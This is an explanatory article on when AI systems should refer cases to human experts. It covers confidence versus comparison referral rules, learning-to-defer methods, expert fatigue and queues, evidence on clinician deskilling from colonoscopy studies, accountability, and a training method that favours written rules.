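With only 100 referrals, the two rules choose the same cases, so a small pilot would not reveal any difference. Under the fallback rule, tripling the expert's hours from that level makes the results worse. An organisation that measured accuracy at several thresholds would notice this and stop at 100 referrals, but it would still miss the gains in group B, where the model is 90% confident and the expert is nearly always right.

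Under the expert-first rule, if a 10-point lead counts as clear, the model keeps only group C and the total is again 894. This differs from the comparison rule with 400 referrals only in who decides group A. That choice doesn't affect accuracy, because the expert and the model would each get 380 of those cases right, as would any random split between them. Accuracy is therefore the same for any expert share from 40% to 80%, provided that the expert handles all of B and D and none of C.

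The designer therefore has to use other criteria, such as the price of 400 extra consultations if the expert is a physician, to decide who handles the largest group of cases.

The model and the expert each get 20 cases in group A wrong, but these may not be the same 20. If they differ, more detailed data might split the group into cases the model handles better and cases the expert handles better.

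### When confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the fallback rule matches the comparison rule, for any number of referrals, if sorting the cases by m(x) gives the same order as sorting them by m(x) − e(x). This condition holds in Madras and colleagues' case of an expert who is equally accurate on all inputs, because subtracting a constant does not change the order. It also holds if the expert struggles with the same cases as the model, as long as the expert's accuracy falls more slowly than the model's. In the example, the groups run D, C, B, A when sorted by m(x) and D, B, A, C when sorted by m(x) − e(x), so only group C is out of place.

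Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which the condition fails, using image classifiers with a larger neural network as the "expert". In the first, the expert was a specialist, trained on every dog photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and on a varying fraction of the other photographs. When it was trained on all the other photographs too, comparing the two networks' confidence was hardly better than the fallback rule. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, the fallback rule kept sending it pictures of things other than dogs, and the comparison did much better.

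That comparison required running the expert on every picture, which defeats the purpose of a cascade. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict, from the first model's output alone, which pictures the expert would handle better. This network also beat the fallback rule.

The second situation involved cases that are hard for everyone. The researchers assigned random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 categories, so neither network could be expected to do better than chance on them. The fallback rule wasted referrals on these images because the first model had low confidence, whereas the learned rules could avoid referring them. In a hospital, a radiologist may be no better than the model at reading a blurred scan, in which case the patient needs a new scan instead of a second reader.

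In the third, the mix of categories changed after training. Both networks were trained on 500 images of each common category and 50 of each rare one, then tested on equal numbers from every category. The larger network did better on the rare categories, and one learned rule reflected this by referring those images to it.

Larger changes in the data are harder to handle. Yu and colleagues tested their river model at ten other measuring stations, with a filter to detect data unlike the training data. The filter flagged every case, so the system sent everything to review. At eight stations, this had the lowest cost of the policies they compared, but only if the reviewer was perfect and had unlimited time. The filter could not have helped a reviewer with time for only a tenth of the cases choose which ones to review.

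The fallback rule has the practical advantage that nobody has to estimate e(x). Suppose an organisation knows the expert's answer, the model's answer and the truth for only 50 past cases from group B. If the expert's and the model's errors are independent, the standard error of the estimated eight-point gap is nearly five points, so the estimate could easily be near zero. Learned rules can also overfit. When Jitkrittum and colleagues gave their dog specialist 8% of the other photographs, its advantage became harder to predict, and one learned rule that did well on its training data failed on new images.

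A simple rule based on the model's confidence has been hard to beat in some recent tests. On the original river data, Yu and colleagues' confidence rule had an average loss of 0.416 per day. A more elaborate estimate of the model's risk of error, using six kinds of signal, ranked errors slightly better but had a loss of 0.567. Two adapted learning-to-defer methods had losses of 1.048 and 1.310, compared with 0.596 for a fully automatic system with its threshold adjusted for the unequal losses. The adapted methods were not full reproductions of the originals, and the data included few errors to learn from.

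*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a pre-registered test in which a small language model's least confident answers were referred to a larger model. The small model was right on 92.7% of 1,218 prompts and the larger one on only 87.5%, but referring the least confident 10% still raised the combined accuracy to 93.4%. A referral rule learned from validation data did no better than referral by confidence at any of the four rates tested, although an ideal choice between the two models would have reached 95.7%.

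These results support starting with a low-effort check of the expert's accuracy at each level of the model's confidence. If the expert is worse than the model at some low confidence level, as in group C, the fallback rule wastes referrals there. If the expert is clearly better at a high confidence level, as in group B, the rule misses some useful referrals.

### Training a model to refer

Learning to defer trains a model to decide which cases to refer to an expert, using past cases that include the expert's answers. In the original version, Madras and colleagues gave the model a second output, the probability of referring the case. The loss for each past case was a weighted average of the model's loss and the expert's loss, with that probability as the expert's weight. Training therefore raised the probability of referral wherever the expert's recorded decisions were better than the model's.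 Madras and colleagues also penalized unequal error rates between demographic groups. If an expert is biased against a group, a less biased model should refer fewer of that group's cases, even if it is uncertain about them.

This loss has a theoretical flaw, as Mozannar and Sontag pointed out. It is not consistent, meaning that minimising it may fail to produce the best division of cases even with unlimited data. They proposed treating "refer" as one more possible answer. A classifier that chooses among K answers gets K + 1 outputs, which are positive and sum to 1. If y is the right answer, p(y) is the output for that answer and p(refer) is the extra output, then the loss on a past case is

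−log p(y) − log p(refer) if the expert was right, and
−log p(y) if the expert was wrong.

Over many cases with the same data x, the average loss is a weighted sum of the negative logarithms of the model's outputs. The weight on each answer is its true probability, and the weight on "refer" is e(x). The sum is smallest when the outputs are proportional to these weights, which add up to 1 + e(x). Training with enough data therefore moves the "refer" output towards e(x) / (1 + e(x)) and each answer's output towards its probability divided by 1 + e(x). "Refer" is then the largest output when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best answer, which is the comparison rule with c = 0.

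If the cases in the worked example have two possible answers, the outputs in group D would be 0.33 and 0.22 for the answers and 0.44 for "refer", so the expert would handle those cases. In group C, the outputs would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, so the model would handle them. In group A, the better answer and "refer" would both be at 0.487, so chance differences in training would decide who handles 400 cases.

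### Training a model to specialise

Training the model and the referral rule together can also change what the model learns. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases and a model that can only separate answers with a straight line. No straight line works for the larger group, but the expert gets every case in it right. A model trained on everything will probably end up with a line that suits neither group. It would do better to fit only the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

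In the four-group example, suppose that retraining raises the model's accuracy by 10 points in group C and lowers it by 10 points in both B and D. The model alone now gets 830 cases right instead of 850. But under the comparison rule the expert handles B and D anyway, so the total for the pair rises from 894 to 914. An organisation that chose the model with the best solo accuracy would wrongly pick the original, which gets fewer cases right when paired with the expert. The retrained model is a worse substitute, though, on days when the expert is away.

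Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained the model and the referral rule together to classify galaxies and to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They computed the loss on a blend of the model's prediction and the person's answer. When the system was almost certain to consult a person, the model's own prediction hardly affected the loss, so training concentrated on the other cases. Joint training had the largest advantage over training the model first and the referral rule afterwards when the model had limited capacity and when one kind of error was worse than the other.

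The benefit of training the classifier and the referral rule together depends on the model being too simple to do everything well. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) measures the richness of a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Let d be this dimension for the classifier and r for the referral rule. For any such classes, there is some set of data and some expert for which training the classifier first adds at least 1/(d + 1) to the error rate. With well-chosen classes, it never adds more than r/d, which is one percentage point if d is 1,000 and r is 10. Developers of a rich model may still need an expert who has information the model lacks, but they lose little by ignoring the expert while they train the model.

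Training in two steps also makes better use of the available data. Most data sets record outcomes but not what a particular expert would have said. The classifier can learn from all of them, and only the referral rule needs the smaller set that includes expert answers.

Joint training is also difficult. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) considers problems in which a linear classifier and a linear referral rule could together make no errors. It proves that no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find a pair even slightly better than coin-tossing, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Earlier training losses, including the one with the extra "refer" output, failed on an artificial problem of this kind. An exact search can solve moderately sized problems and lets the designer cap the percentage of cases referred.

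### Referral rules for a model that is already trained

Because retraining a large modern model is often too expensive, much recent work leaves the model unchanged and learns only when to refer a case to an expert. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) reweight the data in two ways, one favouring cases the model handles well and the other favouring cases the expert handles well. Their system refers a new case if it is sufficiently more typical of the expert-weighted data than of the model-weighted data. Moving the cut-off changes the number of referrals without retraining, which is useful when staffing varies. Soen and colleagues call the comparison rule "Chow's rule", a name that Yu and colleagues use for a confidence threshold.

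In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) refer cases to experts without training a referral rule. They use conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a set of plausible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the model's answer stands. If it has several, the case goes to the expert who has been most accurate at telling those answers apart. For example, a dermatologist who is mediocre overall might be the best person to distinguish two similar-looking kinds of skin lesion in photographs.

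On Bary and colleagues' two data sets, their method needed up to 91.3% fewer labelled answers from each expert than learning to defer, and its accuracy was competitive when such labels were scarce. However, the skin-lesion experts were simulated. The method uses knowledge of the experts to choose among them, but it decides whether to refer a case based only on the model's uncertainty. It can therefore make the same mistake as the fallback rule in group C if every available expert is worse than the model. Bary and colleagues partly guard against this by tuning the chosen probability to maximise the whole system's accuracy.

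### Several experts

With more than one expert, the comparison rule refers a case to the best of them if that person is more likely than the model to be right. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an expert can make the system less accurate, even though the system could in principle ignore the new expert. The researchers gave an image classifier a growing team of simulated experts on dogs, each with a different speciality, and the accuracy of the whole system fell as the team grew.

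Adding experts makes it harder to train the classifier because of how the training loss works. The standard extension of Mozannar and Sontag's method adds a "refer" output for each expert and rewards every expert who was right. The target output for each answer is then its probability divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. For example, a case might have two possible answers, where the right one has a probability of 70%. With one expert who is right 80% of the time, the targets for the two answers are 0.39 and 0.17. With five such experts, they are 0.14 and 0.06. The gap between the answers shrinks from 0.22 to 0.08, and a smaller gap is harder to learn.

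Their remedy is to reward, for each training case, only the expert with the highest "refer" output among those who answered correctly. This keeps the total close to what it would be with a single expert, and they proved that the method still leads to the best division of cases given enough data.

### Experts who tire

All the rules so far treat e(x) as fixed, but people's accuracy changes over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In group B of the worked example, a drop of that size would take the expert from 98% to 87%, below the model's 90%, so the cases should then stay with the model.

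Mou and colleagues model an expert's accuracy as varying over time as well as from case to case. Their system takes into account how far into the session the expert is and whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it by replaying the actual answers of three annotators whose accuracy had changed while they labelled small photographs. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a standard system that ignored time, though the smallest gain could have been chance. For chest X-rays, they simulated a radiologist's working week and exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart, so those gains are weak evidence of how much a real department would benefit.

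Most of the improvement came from accounting for how an expert's performance usually changes over a session. In the simulated version of the photograph test, withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a timetable that sends experts fewer borderline cases late in a shift, without tracking anyone's errors. Feedback mattered more when the expert didn't follow the usual pattern.

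Referrals themselves tire the expert, which a timetable does not account for. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) include the expert's accumulated workload in the referral decision, using fatigue curves based on psychological research. The decision then reflects that referring a case now makes the expert slightly less accurate on later cases.

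### Queues and missing feedback

Referred cases may also have to wait. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that passes questions to a queue of experts. Each question in the queue costs something for every period it waits, so a new referral can delay the ones that follow. The best policy is still a confidence threshold, but one that depends on the backlog and the time remaining. The system refers a question if the model's accuracy at that level of confidence is below

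1 − (cost of adding a question to the queue) / (cost of a wrong answer).

If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for a referral when the queue is empty, the threshold is 90%. If a backlog raises the referral penalty to 4, the threshold drops to 60%. In the paper's experiments with mathematical and medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts cleared each question before the next arrived, but was essential when they were slower. The paper assumes that experts are always right, so this is a fallback rule with a moving threshold. With fallible experts, the referral penalty could serve as c in the comparison rule.

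The system must also estimate the model's accuracy while it operates, and it can check an answer only if an expert reviews the question. A run of lucky answers early on can therefore make the model look so reliable that the system stops referring questions, and nobody discovers the mistake. To prevent this, the system uses an estimate near the bottom of the range that the evidence allows. It refers more questions at first, and the estimate rises as reviewed answers accumulate.

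The opposite problem arises with the expert's accuracy, which the system can observe only on referred cases. If it stops referring cases to a tired radiologist, it will not detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally referring a case to check. In the worked example, that would mean sending the expert a few cases from group C to find out whether the expert is still worse than the model there. Each of these referrals would lose 0.10 of a right answer on average.

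## Reasons for and against relying on experts in well-understood cases

When an expert and a model are equally accurate on a group of cases, accuracy is no reason to prefer either. This was true of 400 of the 1,000 cases in the four-group example. It is often true of well-understood cases, because a sound guideline and a model trained on plenty of data will usually reach the same answers. The choice then depends on the organisation's other needs and on whether the expert is a person or a set of written rules. Several of the arguments apply to only one kind of expert. The concern about getting out of practice, for example, applies to people but not to written rules.

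### Aims missing from the training target

When a model and an expert tie on a test, it usually means that they predict the recorded outcome equally well, but the expert may also have aims beyond that outcome. Pradier and colleagues give the example of not prescribing stimulating drugs to a patient with insomnia. A model trained only to predict whether a drug will relieve depression would not learn that rule, and a test of its accuracy would not reveal the omission.

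*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studied child protection hotlines, where call workers decide whether a social worker should visit a family reported for abuse or neglect. The models that advise them predict whether the child will go into foster care, since the records contain that outcome. A visit can also help a family that stays together, but under this target it counts as a false alarm. The study found cases that call workers treated as high-risk and that the target did not fully capture. A call worker could therefore predict foster care only as well as the model and still be better at finding children who need help. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls such systematic gaps between the recorded outcome and the one experts care about "target variable bias".

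De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated the problem using emergency-department records. The recorded outcome was hospitalisation, but patients who were over 65 or in severe pain also needed priority. The simulated triage staff judged those patients accurately and guessed at random about younger, pain-free patients who would need a hospital bed. Each model's score was its chance of ranking a random patient who needed priority above one who did not. A model trained on hospitalisations scored 0.796, and one trained on the staff's decisions scored 0.544, little better than chance. A model that learned from the staff where they were consistent, and from hospitalisations elsewhere, scored 0.858. The simulation assumes that staff are right where they are consistent, so it shows how much their knowledge could add if they have it.

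An organisation that can state the aim missing from a model's training target may not need an expert to pursue it. For example, it can block stimulating drugs for any patient whose record mentions insomnia and leave the other choices to the model. An expert is more useful when the aim is hard to state in advance or depends on facts nobody records, such as how much a patient would mind a side effect. Some missing aims also deserve no weight, such as a doctor's aim of avoiding lawsuits by admitting patients.

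### Ties measured on little data

If an expert and a model each get 95% of 200 test cases right, and their errors are independent, their true accuracy could plausibly differ by as much as four percentage points in either direction. With 2,000 cases, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points. Medical data sets are often small, and Pradier and colleagues list several reasons, including confidentiality and differences between patients and between clinicians' habits.

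This uncertainty doesn't by itself favour the expert, because the expert could equally be four points worse. It favours a guideline only if the guideline rests on evidence from outside the test set, such as clinical trials or long use in other hospitals. Changes over time, such as a new mix of patients, can make a model's training data unrepresentative, but they can also make a guideline obsolete, and retraining a model may take less time than revising a guideline.

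### Decisions that people can inspect

If a bank refuses an applicant a loan because the repayments would exceed 40% of her income, she can check the arithmetic, correct the income figure or argue that the 40% limit is too strict. A model's risk score gives her less to check or dispute. Pradier and colleagues argue that models are easier to inspect, audit and trust when they agree with human rules as far as possible.

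The argument supports written rules much more than it supports human experts. A loan officer's hunch is no easier to contest than a risk score. It also supports simple models, since anyone can recalculate a points score such as HEART. Even a complex model is easier to examine than a person for some purposes. An auditor can run it on thousands of invented applications, change only the applicant's sex, and see which outputs change.

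### Practice on ordinary cases

If an AI handles the well-understood cases, experts may lose some of the skill they need for the rest. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft, where automatic systems handled normal operation and a human took over when something went wrong. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and people are slower to recall knowledge they seldom need. The operator also loses track of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must suddenly take over has no time for that. These takeovers require more skill than normal operation, yet the operator has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to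 intervene.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. People who handle only unusual cases and critical failures lack the awareness that comes from routine work, and junior staff lose the narrow, repetitive tasks that would have made them experts.

The risk that experts lose skill through lack of practice depends on how many cases an AI system refers to them. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience as part of their normal work. A radiologist who is referred 30% of a hospital's scans also practises all day, though on an unrepresentative set of patients. The risk is greater for a physician who receives two referrals a month.

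Skills can fade when automation takes over. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes accountants who could no longer do several routine tasks after losing an automated accounting system they had used for more than a decade. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did.

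### What happened to colonoscopy

The most discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, whether the software was on depended on the date of the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after it, all done without AI. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

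The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding one were about 31% lower. The average number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the fall seems to have been in less advanced growths.

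Switching the software on and off by date allows a fair comparison of procedures with and without AI in the same period, but this study compared two different periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) judged that the two groups of patients probably still differed despite the adjustments. She also pointed out that the study lacked data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends looking as the camera comes out. Busier doctors may have looked for less time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

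Another reason for caution is that doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had found earlier without AI, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload, or a general loss of attention, would lower detection rates both with and without AI, but a loss of unaided skill alone would not obviously lower the rate with AI.

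The study also doesn't test Bainbridge's explanation very well, because the doctors were still practicing without AI. They did about four-fifths as many unaided procedures in the second period as in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who regularly use AI become less motivated and focused when it is off.

Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases.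 The 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors' odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12, which is compatible with a modest loss but excludes one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers 4,712 matched patients at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline over three years. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve anyway over that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

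The Polish and Norwegian findings could both be right. The Polish doctors alternated between aided and unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, so the effect may be temporary. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths smaller than 5 mm, which an inattentive doctor might be most likely to miss.

In all three studies, doctors still examined every patient themselves. A referral rule takes ordinary cases away from the expert altogether, as the accounting system did, so its effect on skill could be larger. The colonoscopy studies are therefore weak evidence for or against the practice argument.

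### When losing a skill is acceptable

A loss of unaided skill matters less if experts rarely work unaided. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which adenoma detection was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. If AI raises detection by 8 points when it is on, and lost skill lowers it by 6 points when AI is off, patients benefit on average if AI is used in more than 43% of procedures.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such trials overstate the benefit of AI, because exposure to it may already have made doctors in the comparison groups worse at working unaided. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' facilities that largely avoids this problem. The study compared 42 randomly selected facilities that had the AI devices with 97 control facilities, and detection was higher with AI whatever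 the doctor's skill.

Some skills also stop being necessary. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, "they don't need to open the belly." Many diagnostic skills could become unnecessary too, as long as the model is available when someone needs it and its failures are rare or easy to notice.

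### Keeping skills by other means

Even where the practice argument holds, it justifies giving experts only some routine cases. Gan and Gan describe American rules that set minimum amounts of practice. To stay active, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter, and one who falls short needs 40 hours of supervised work before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) lists comparable measures for AI, including settings where AI is not used, a minimum number of cases someone must handle unaided before they may use it, and a requirement to commit to a judgement before consulting it.

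A hospital could send its experts a random sample of routine cases. If 1,000 such cases arrive each month, a 5% sample gives the experts 50. When the experts and the model are equally accurate, this takes up the experts' time but doesn't reduce accuracy. It also keeps estimates of the experts' and the model's accuracy on routine cases up to date.

The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that sampling would be enough. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their procedures without it, on dates unrelated to how difficult the cases were. If their decline was real and AI caused it, practicing without AI on nearly half of all cases did not prevent it. Requiring experts to make their own judgment before seeing the model's answer might do more to reduce inattention. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American, "There is no established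 solution against deskilling right now."

Simulation is the other main option. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where managers would not allow that. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for emergencies has to teach general strategies. Gan and Gan cite evidence that simulation combined with deliberate practice has taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training, but caution that designed exercises may not cover the range of cases found in routine work.

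Simulation should suit some jobs better than others. A radiology department can build exercises from old scans with known outcomes, include as many rare diseases as it likes and give immediate feedback. A conversation with a frightened patient is much harder to simulate.

Trainees are a separate case because they have no skill to preserve yet. Scientific American describes a randomised trial in which 52 software engineers did a coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. By contrast, in field experiments on lung cancer diagnosis, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that AI input during training improved novices' accuracy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes tracking what junior staff can do and assigning them tasks at the edge of their ability.

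An organisation that lets its budget process decide how much staff practise will probably end up with less practice as its AI improves. Gan and Gan model an organisation that pays for both staff skill and undetected errors. The better its automated checker, the fewer errors additional human skill prevents while the checker works, so the organisation spends less on skill. In their simulated example, the organisation with the weakest of three checkers detects 86.8% of errors normally and 75.0% at the start of an outage. The one with the best checker detects 99.3% normally but only 21.5% at the start of an outage, because it has stopped paying for practice. It still has the lowest expected cost overall. A manager who wants a minimum level of detection during outages has to set one explicitly.

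### Who answers for the result

People who see only the cases that a model refers to them may still have to answer for the whole system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The public and the courts may blame the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, rather than the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

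One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from the level in another tank, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring filter problems and the operators were getting wrong information in the control room.

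A radiologist whose name is on every report, but who reads only the scans that the model refers to her, is in a similar position. She cannot catch the model's confident mistakes because she never sees them. The hospital could have her read every scan, but if she then has only ten seconds for each, she will approve most of what the model proposes and be even easier to blame. Handling more routine cases would not have helped the Three Mile Island operators either, because they lacked a gauge. The hospital could instead take responsibility for the automated reports itself and hold her to account only for the scans she reads. Elish's argument therefore supports matching responsibility to information, time and authority, which an organisation can do whether experts handle a large or small share of cases.

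### The price of an expert's time

The main argument against giving experts the tied cases is that this prevents no errors, while spending the same time on cases where the expert is better does. Giving experts these cases may also cause errors if referrals tire them, as Zhang and colleagues assume. For example, if doubling an expert's caseload from 400 to 800 lowers her accuracy by two percentage points across all 800 cases, the drop causes 16 extra errors.

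Routine cases are also the easiest to automate safely. There are many of them, so errors show up quickly in the statistics, and there is often a guideline to check the model against. If the expert is a set of written rules, the organisation can run both the rules and the model on every case and send a person only the disagreements. Suppose each is right on 95% of 400 yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent. They would disagree on about 38 cases and make the same mistake on only about one. However, if the model learned from decisions that followed the guideline, the two may share most of their mistakes, and the comparison would catch few of them.

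This objection doesn't apply to a written rule that decides cases on its own, because such a rule takes no expert time. The objection is also weaker if experts have time to spare.

### Agreement is not proof

Experts often disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that research has generally found low consistency among experts, but they rely only on the cases where experts agree. If "well understood" means that experts agree, the definition already excludes most inconsistent judgements.

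Even when experts agree, they may share a bias or a mistaken belief. De-Arteaga and colleagues state that one cannot tell from records of decisions whether a shared belief is correct. Their method ignores moderate bias, but at their example setting it could learn a bias if experts made the same decision for some group at least 95% of the time. They suggest checking whether learning from the experts changes how often the model flags people in different demographic groups, though such a change could also mean the model has become fairer.

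The most widely shared judgements can also be the least tested. If call workers never send anyone to a certain kind of family, nobody finds out what a visit would have revealed. De-Arteaga and colleagues see this as a reason to learn from the experts, since there is no other information about such cases. It is equally a reason to investigate a few of those families anyway, because the records would look the same if the experts were all following an outdated rule.

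### When the model pulls ahead

Models and experts tie less often as models overtake experts on more tasks, and even the expert-first rule assigns a case to the model once the model is clearly better. Asking the expert to check the model's answers may not help. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), which summarizes a *JAMA* article, warns that physician supervision may sometimes reduce accuracy because clinicians can be unreliable judges of when to trust a model.

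The arguments about missing aims and responsibility still hold, since they don't depend on who predicts the recorded outcome better. The practice argument holds too, but practice on real patients now causes extra errors. If the model is five percentage points more accurate, giving the expert 50 routine cases a month adds two or three errors a month on average. Simulated cases don't put anyone at risk, so they become more attractive as the model's lead grows.

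### Checks for a particular workplace

The table lists what has to be true for each argument to carry weight in a given workplace, and a way to find out.

| Argument | What must be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| For the expert: missing aims | Experts pursue a legitimate aim that the target omits and nobody can write as a rule | Collect experts' reasons for disagreeing with the model, and have outsiders sort them |
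| For the expert: fragile ties | The expert's rules rest on evidence from beyond the local data | Trace the rules to their evidence, and recalculate both accuracies by site and by month |
| For the expert: inspection | The file contains the real reasons, and someone uses them | Ask an outsider to reconstruct 20 decisions, and count successful appeals |
| For the expert: practice | Experts must sometimes work unaided, and they get worse without ordinary cases | Test them regularly without the model |
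| For the expert: responsibility | The expert has the information, time and authority to change the result | Time the reviews, and count how often experts overrule the model |
| For the model: scarce time | Experts would do more good elsewhere | Compare the gain per referral across groups of cases |
| For the model: unreliable experts | Experts disagree on identical cases, or agree on wrong answers | Give several experts the same cases separately, and follow up a random few that all decide alike |
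| For the model: easy checking | Outcomes arrive soon enough to reveal the model's errors | Measure the delay, and plant known errors to see who notices |
| For the model: rarer ties | The model has a clear lead or soon will | Repeat the comparison with each new version |

Testing experts without the model takes the most work. *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes deskilling as highly visible, because people do worse on assessments that they used to pass, but this is only true if someone keeps assessing them. Gan and Gan recommend using new cases whose right answers are known independently, planting errors if real ones are too rare, and counting false alarms as well as misses. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects everything would look perfect. Their measure of skill is

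d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good cases wrongly flagged),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good cases has a d′ of 0 + 1.645 = 1.645. Catching 90% with the same false alarms requires 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93.

In a test with 100 faulty cases and 100 good ones, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 for a reviewer who catches half of the errors. The test can distinguish that reviewer from one who catches 90%, but it cannot reliably detect a fall from 50% to 40%, which changes d′ by only 0.25. To detect a fall that small, a department would need to use more cases or pool results across its staff.

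The results also show how large a margin the staff need. Suppose the skill measure falls by 10% a month, and retraining starts when the model fails but takes effect only in the fourth month. The staff must start about 37% above the minimum, because 1/0.9³ is 1.37. If the organisation can safely postpone its decisions until the model is working again, it may not need the reserve at all.

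## Build a system that follows experts wherever accuracy allows

Ordinary training leaves near-ties to chance, so an organisation that wants experts to decide them has to train the system to prefer experts. Pradier and colleagues did this for written rules, in a system they call Preferential Mixture-of-Experts. In machine learning, a mixture of experts is a group of predictors with a gate that sets how much weight each one gets in each case. Usually all the predictors are trained models, but here one is a fixed set of human rules. Training makes the gate rely on those rules as much as it can without losing more than a set amount of performance.

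### Rules, a model and a gate

The rule function, g(x), takes a patient's recorded data x and returns either a prediction or "not applicable". It never changes during training. The model, f(x), learns from past patients and gives a probability for each possible answer. The gate, ρ(x), is the weight on the rules, between 0 and 1. Where a rule applies, the system predicts

ρ(x) g(x) + (1 − ρ(x)) f(x),

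and elsewhere it uses f(x) alone.

In the experiments, the model and the gate were both logistic regressions, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a number between 0 and 1. A clinician can therefore see from the weights which features move the gate towards the rules.

Training has two stages. The first has no preference for the rules and simply minimises a loss, L. For each patient, the loss is −ln of the probability that the system gave to what actually happened. L adds these up and includes a penalty that pushes most of the gate's weights to zero. Call the lowest loss found L*. The second stage starts from that solution and adjusts the gate to

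minimise −Σ ln ρ(x), subject to L ≤ (1 + ε) L*,

where the sum runs over all patients. Pradier and colleagues set the margin ε at 0.1, so favouring the rules could raise the loss by up to 10%. Meanwhile the model keeps learning, which lets it specialise in patients for whom the rules are missing or wrong.

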